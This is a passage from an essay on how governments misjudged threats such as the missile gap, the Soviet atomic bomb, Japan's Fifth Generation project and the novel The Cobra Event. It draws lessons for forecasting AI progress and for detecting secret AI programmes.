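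After overestimating Soviet missile numbers in the missile gap, the agencies made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* describes a general tendency in the 1960s to underestimate future Soviet forces, because analysts did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. Officials who responded to the missile gap by discounting every high estimate would have been wrong for much of the next decade.

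### Japan's computers and an American military programme

In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers that could reason. *Project START*, published in the computer science journal *Communications of the ACM*, names three programmes that "emerged as a response": MCC in the United States, ESPRIT in Europe and Alvey in Britain. Many accounts add a fourth, the Strategic Computing programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

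It is hard to tell how much alarm about Japan influenced DARPA's plan *Strategic Computing*, issued on 28 October 1983. The plan opens with "critical problems in defense" and the chance to exploit recent advances, rather than with Japan. But a request for defence money would stress defence whatever had prompted it. Fear of Japan may have made Congress more willing to fund research that DARPA already wanted to do. Japan was also an American ally whose project was meant to help its industry, so the alarm was not about a country that the American armed forces expected to fight.

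DARPA promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement inside the agency about making such promises. Robert Kahn, who led its computing research, thought technology was too unpredictable for anyone to name the final products in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also knew the work was uncertain, but believed the agency had to name products if it wanted a bigger budget. Cooper won Washington's support for the programme.

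Like the details in *AI 2027*, Cooper's promises made an uncertain future more concrete. Congress and the armed forces could also hold the researchers to them.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) covers DARPA's "quest for machine intelligence" from 1983 to 1993. The quest did not succeed. In 1993 the US Army had no vehicle that could scout ahead of its troops alone, and fighter pilots had no artificial assistant of the kind DARPA had described. Japan's project had also ended without giving its computer companies the lead that other countries had feared.

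Driverless cars now carry passengers in several cities, so the promised vehicle was more realistic than it seemed in 1993. Someone who expected such vehicles in 1983 was right about the technology but decades too early. An army that had relied on the early date when planning its scouting units would still have had no scouts for thirty years.

Japan's Fifth Generation plan, which alarmed other governments, described only goals, as does China's 2030 target for AI. The plan's failure shows that a determined government with a detailed plan can still fail, although this doesn't make it likely that China will.

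### A film and a novel reach the White House

On 8 June 1983 President Reagan told a meeting of cabinet members and congressmen about *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, nobody else in the room had seen it, so he described the plot. Kaplan (2016) writes that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

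Vessey came back a week later and said that the problem was "much worse than you think". Officials spent the next 15 months on memos and studies, and Reagan then signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security. The directive is an official document, but the story of the question comes from Kaplan's reporting, not from a declassified record of the meeting.

Vessey could hardly have discovered the problem in a week, so people in the government probably knew about it already. If so, the film led the president to ask about something that specialists knew but had not brought to his attention. They might have obtained a similar directive if he had not asked, but probably later.

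Reagan used the film well. He asked whether outsiders could break into sensitive computers, and waited for an answer from someone who could find out. He didn't order a defence against a teenager starting a war, or ask when one would. Although its plot was a fantasy, the film corrected an underestimate of how vulnerable those computers were.

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, a scientist makes an engineered virus in his New York apartment. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, quotes an account in which President Clinton asked cabinet members and the Speaker of the House whether they had read the book, and took the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, aside to ask if the plot was plausible. On 10 April 1998 Clinton met outside scientists and senior officials at the White House. The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation*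 (1998) lists the geneticist Craig Venter and the Nobel prizewinner Joshua Lederberg among those present.

The scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, says that Clinton held the meeting because he had read the novel. An article reposted on Slashdot says that the resulting discussions led him to quadruple funding for biodefence preparedness by the end of his presidency. In 1998, MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* criticised the spending as an exaggerated response to a work of fiction, and said that the book had apparently inspired the policy "at least in part".

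Clinton had been issuing orders on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction since 1994, three years before Preston's novel came out. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes two other causes of concern that had nothing to do with Preston. The defector Ken Alibek had revealed a vast Soviet biological weapons programme, and Americans were vulnerable to smallpox because routine vaccination had stopped in 1972. Lederberg was already campaigning for better biodefence. Preston also thanked more than a hundred experts in his acknowledgements, including officials in Clinton's own administration. Some of the material in the novel had therefore come from the same government that Clinton asked to judge whether it was plausible.

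Critics soon dismissed the novel's virus as implausible, according to Time, and at a 1999 meeting government biodefence experts unanimously named smallpox as the main danger. The novel therefore seems to have had more effect on how urgently Clinton wanted action than on which disease the experts prepared for.

The attack that came in 2001 used anthrax, sent in letters, rather than smallpox or an engineered virus. Five people died. The government had meanwhile built up a national stockpile of medical supplies, which it drew on in the coronavirus pandemic of 2020. Supplies and trained staff can help in an emergency nobody predicted, but a vaccine against one imaginary virus would have been wasted.

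### The Soviet atomic bomb

At the start of the Cold War, American analysts seriously underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. According to an in-house CIA history, by July 1948 they thought the Soviet Union could have one by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. They repeated these dates in a report on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

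Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told Congress that an error of only a "few months" in forecasting the first Soviet atomic bomb was not a surprise, according to the National Security Archive. He was measuring from the earliest forecast date, mid-1950, which was about ten months off. Measured from the most probable date, the error was almost four years. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, as reproduced by the Atomic Archive, says a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible", so the analysts had given little weight to the date Hillenkoetter used in his defence.

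One CIA estimate had called any attempt to predict Soviet production over ten years "at best educated guesswork". The first solid evidence then misled American analysts. In an estimate published by the National Security Archive, a joint committee of American agencies reported definite proof that the Soviet Union had begun making heavy water on a large scale. Heavy water can be used in reactors that produce plutonium for bombs. The committee calculated that if the Soviet Union used only reactors of this kind, it could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951.

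The calculation may have been right, but the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the Soviet Union had chosen a reactor that used graphite instead of heavy water. The committee had based its timeline for the whole programme on one route to the bomb. An agency that judged a rival's AI only by its supply of advanced chips could make the same mistake if the rival found a method that needed fewer of them.

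The US Air Force had prepared to detect a Soviet atomic test. On 3 September 1949, five days after the first test, a weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, and four months later he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

### How the errors came to light

The evidence that corrected these beliefs arrived at very different speeds.

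| Case | Mistaken belief | What corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs | Satellites and a spy | Nearly four years |
| Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence was about ten years away | The projects' own results | About ten years |
| *WarGames* | Outsiders could not get into sensitive military computers | The general's inquiry | One week |
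| *The Cobra Event* | One person could make an unstoppable virus at home | Criticism from experts | Soon after publication |
| Soviet atomic bomb | The Soviet Union probably needed until 1953 | Debris from the test | Less than a month after the test |

Vessey was the quickest because he had to ask only about American computers. Similarly, a government can test its own AI. It can also download and test many of the best Chinese models, whereas the CIA had no comparable way to test Soviet missiles.

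Secret AI work is much harder to check for than missiles or nuclear tests. A large missile force needed many bases beside railways, so photographs of half the likely areas could show that it did not exist. Because a secret AI project might need only one data centre, a failed search should reassure a government much less. A new algorithm also produces no airborne debris that a plane could collect, unlike a nuclear test.

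Time also matters more with AI. American leaders could tolerate the missile gap for almost four years because the number of Soviet missiles grew slowly. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double about eleven times in such a period, a roughly 2,000-fold increase. A correction that took that long would describe systems no longer in use, and a real danger might have emerged by then even if the original alarm was false.

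Other conditions look similar to those of the missile gap. AI companies gain from high expectations, as the Air Force and missile makers did. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength to deter his enemies, and a government that is behind in AI has the same reason to exaggerate. Politicians again have incomplete information, and those who see classified intelligence can't always use it to answer critics.

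### Why five cases give no base rate

The five mistakes above are too few to show whether alarming forecasts usually exaggerate. Three were mainly overestimates, and two, about the Soviet bomb and the security of American computers, were underestimates. Even if these were a random sample of all such mistakes, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of overestimates would run from about 15 to 95 per cent.

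The cases in this section are not a random sample. Historians write about the missile gap because it was an error that affected a presidential election, and about *WarGames* because a president watched it and a directive followed. Few people remember a dull forecast that turned out to be right, and a false alarm that officials ignored may have left only a memo in a closed file. These forgotten cases could easily outnumber the famous ones.

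The number of errors also depends on how someone classifies the cases. The bomber gap and the missile gap could count as one error or two. The forecast of the Soviet bomb was wrong by ten months or by four years, depending on the date chosen. *The Cobra Event* exaggerated the virus but not the country's lack of preparation, so critics and supporters of Clinton's spending could disagree about whether to count it as an error.

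A fairer count would take a complete series of old forecasts, such as every American estimate of Soviet weapons over thirty years, and grade each one by rules fixed in advance. For Soviet ICBMs alone, it would include years of overestimates followed by years of underestimates. Even a complete count would mostly cover weapons that analysts could photograph, so it would be a poor guide to how often governments misjudge an AI system they cannot see.
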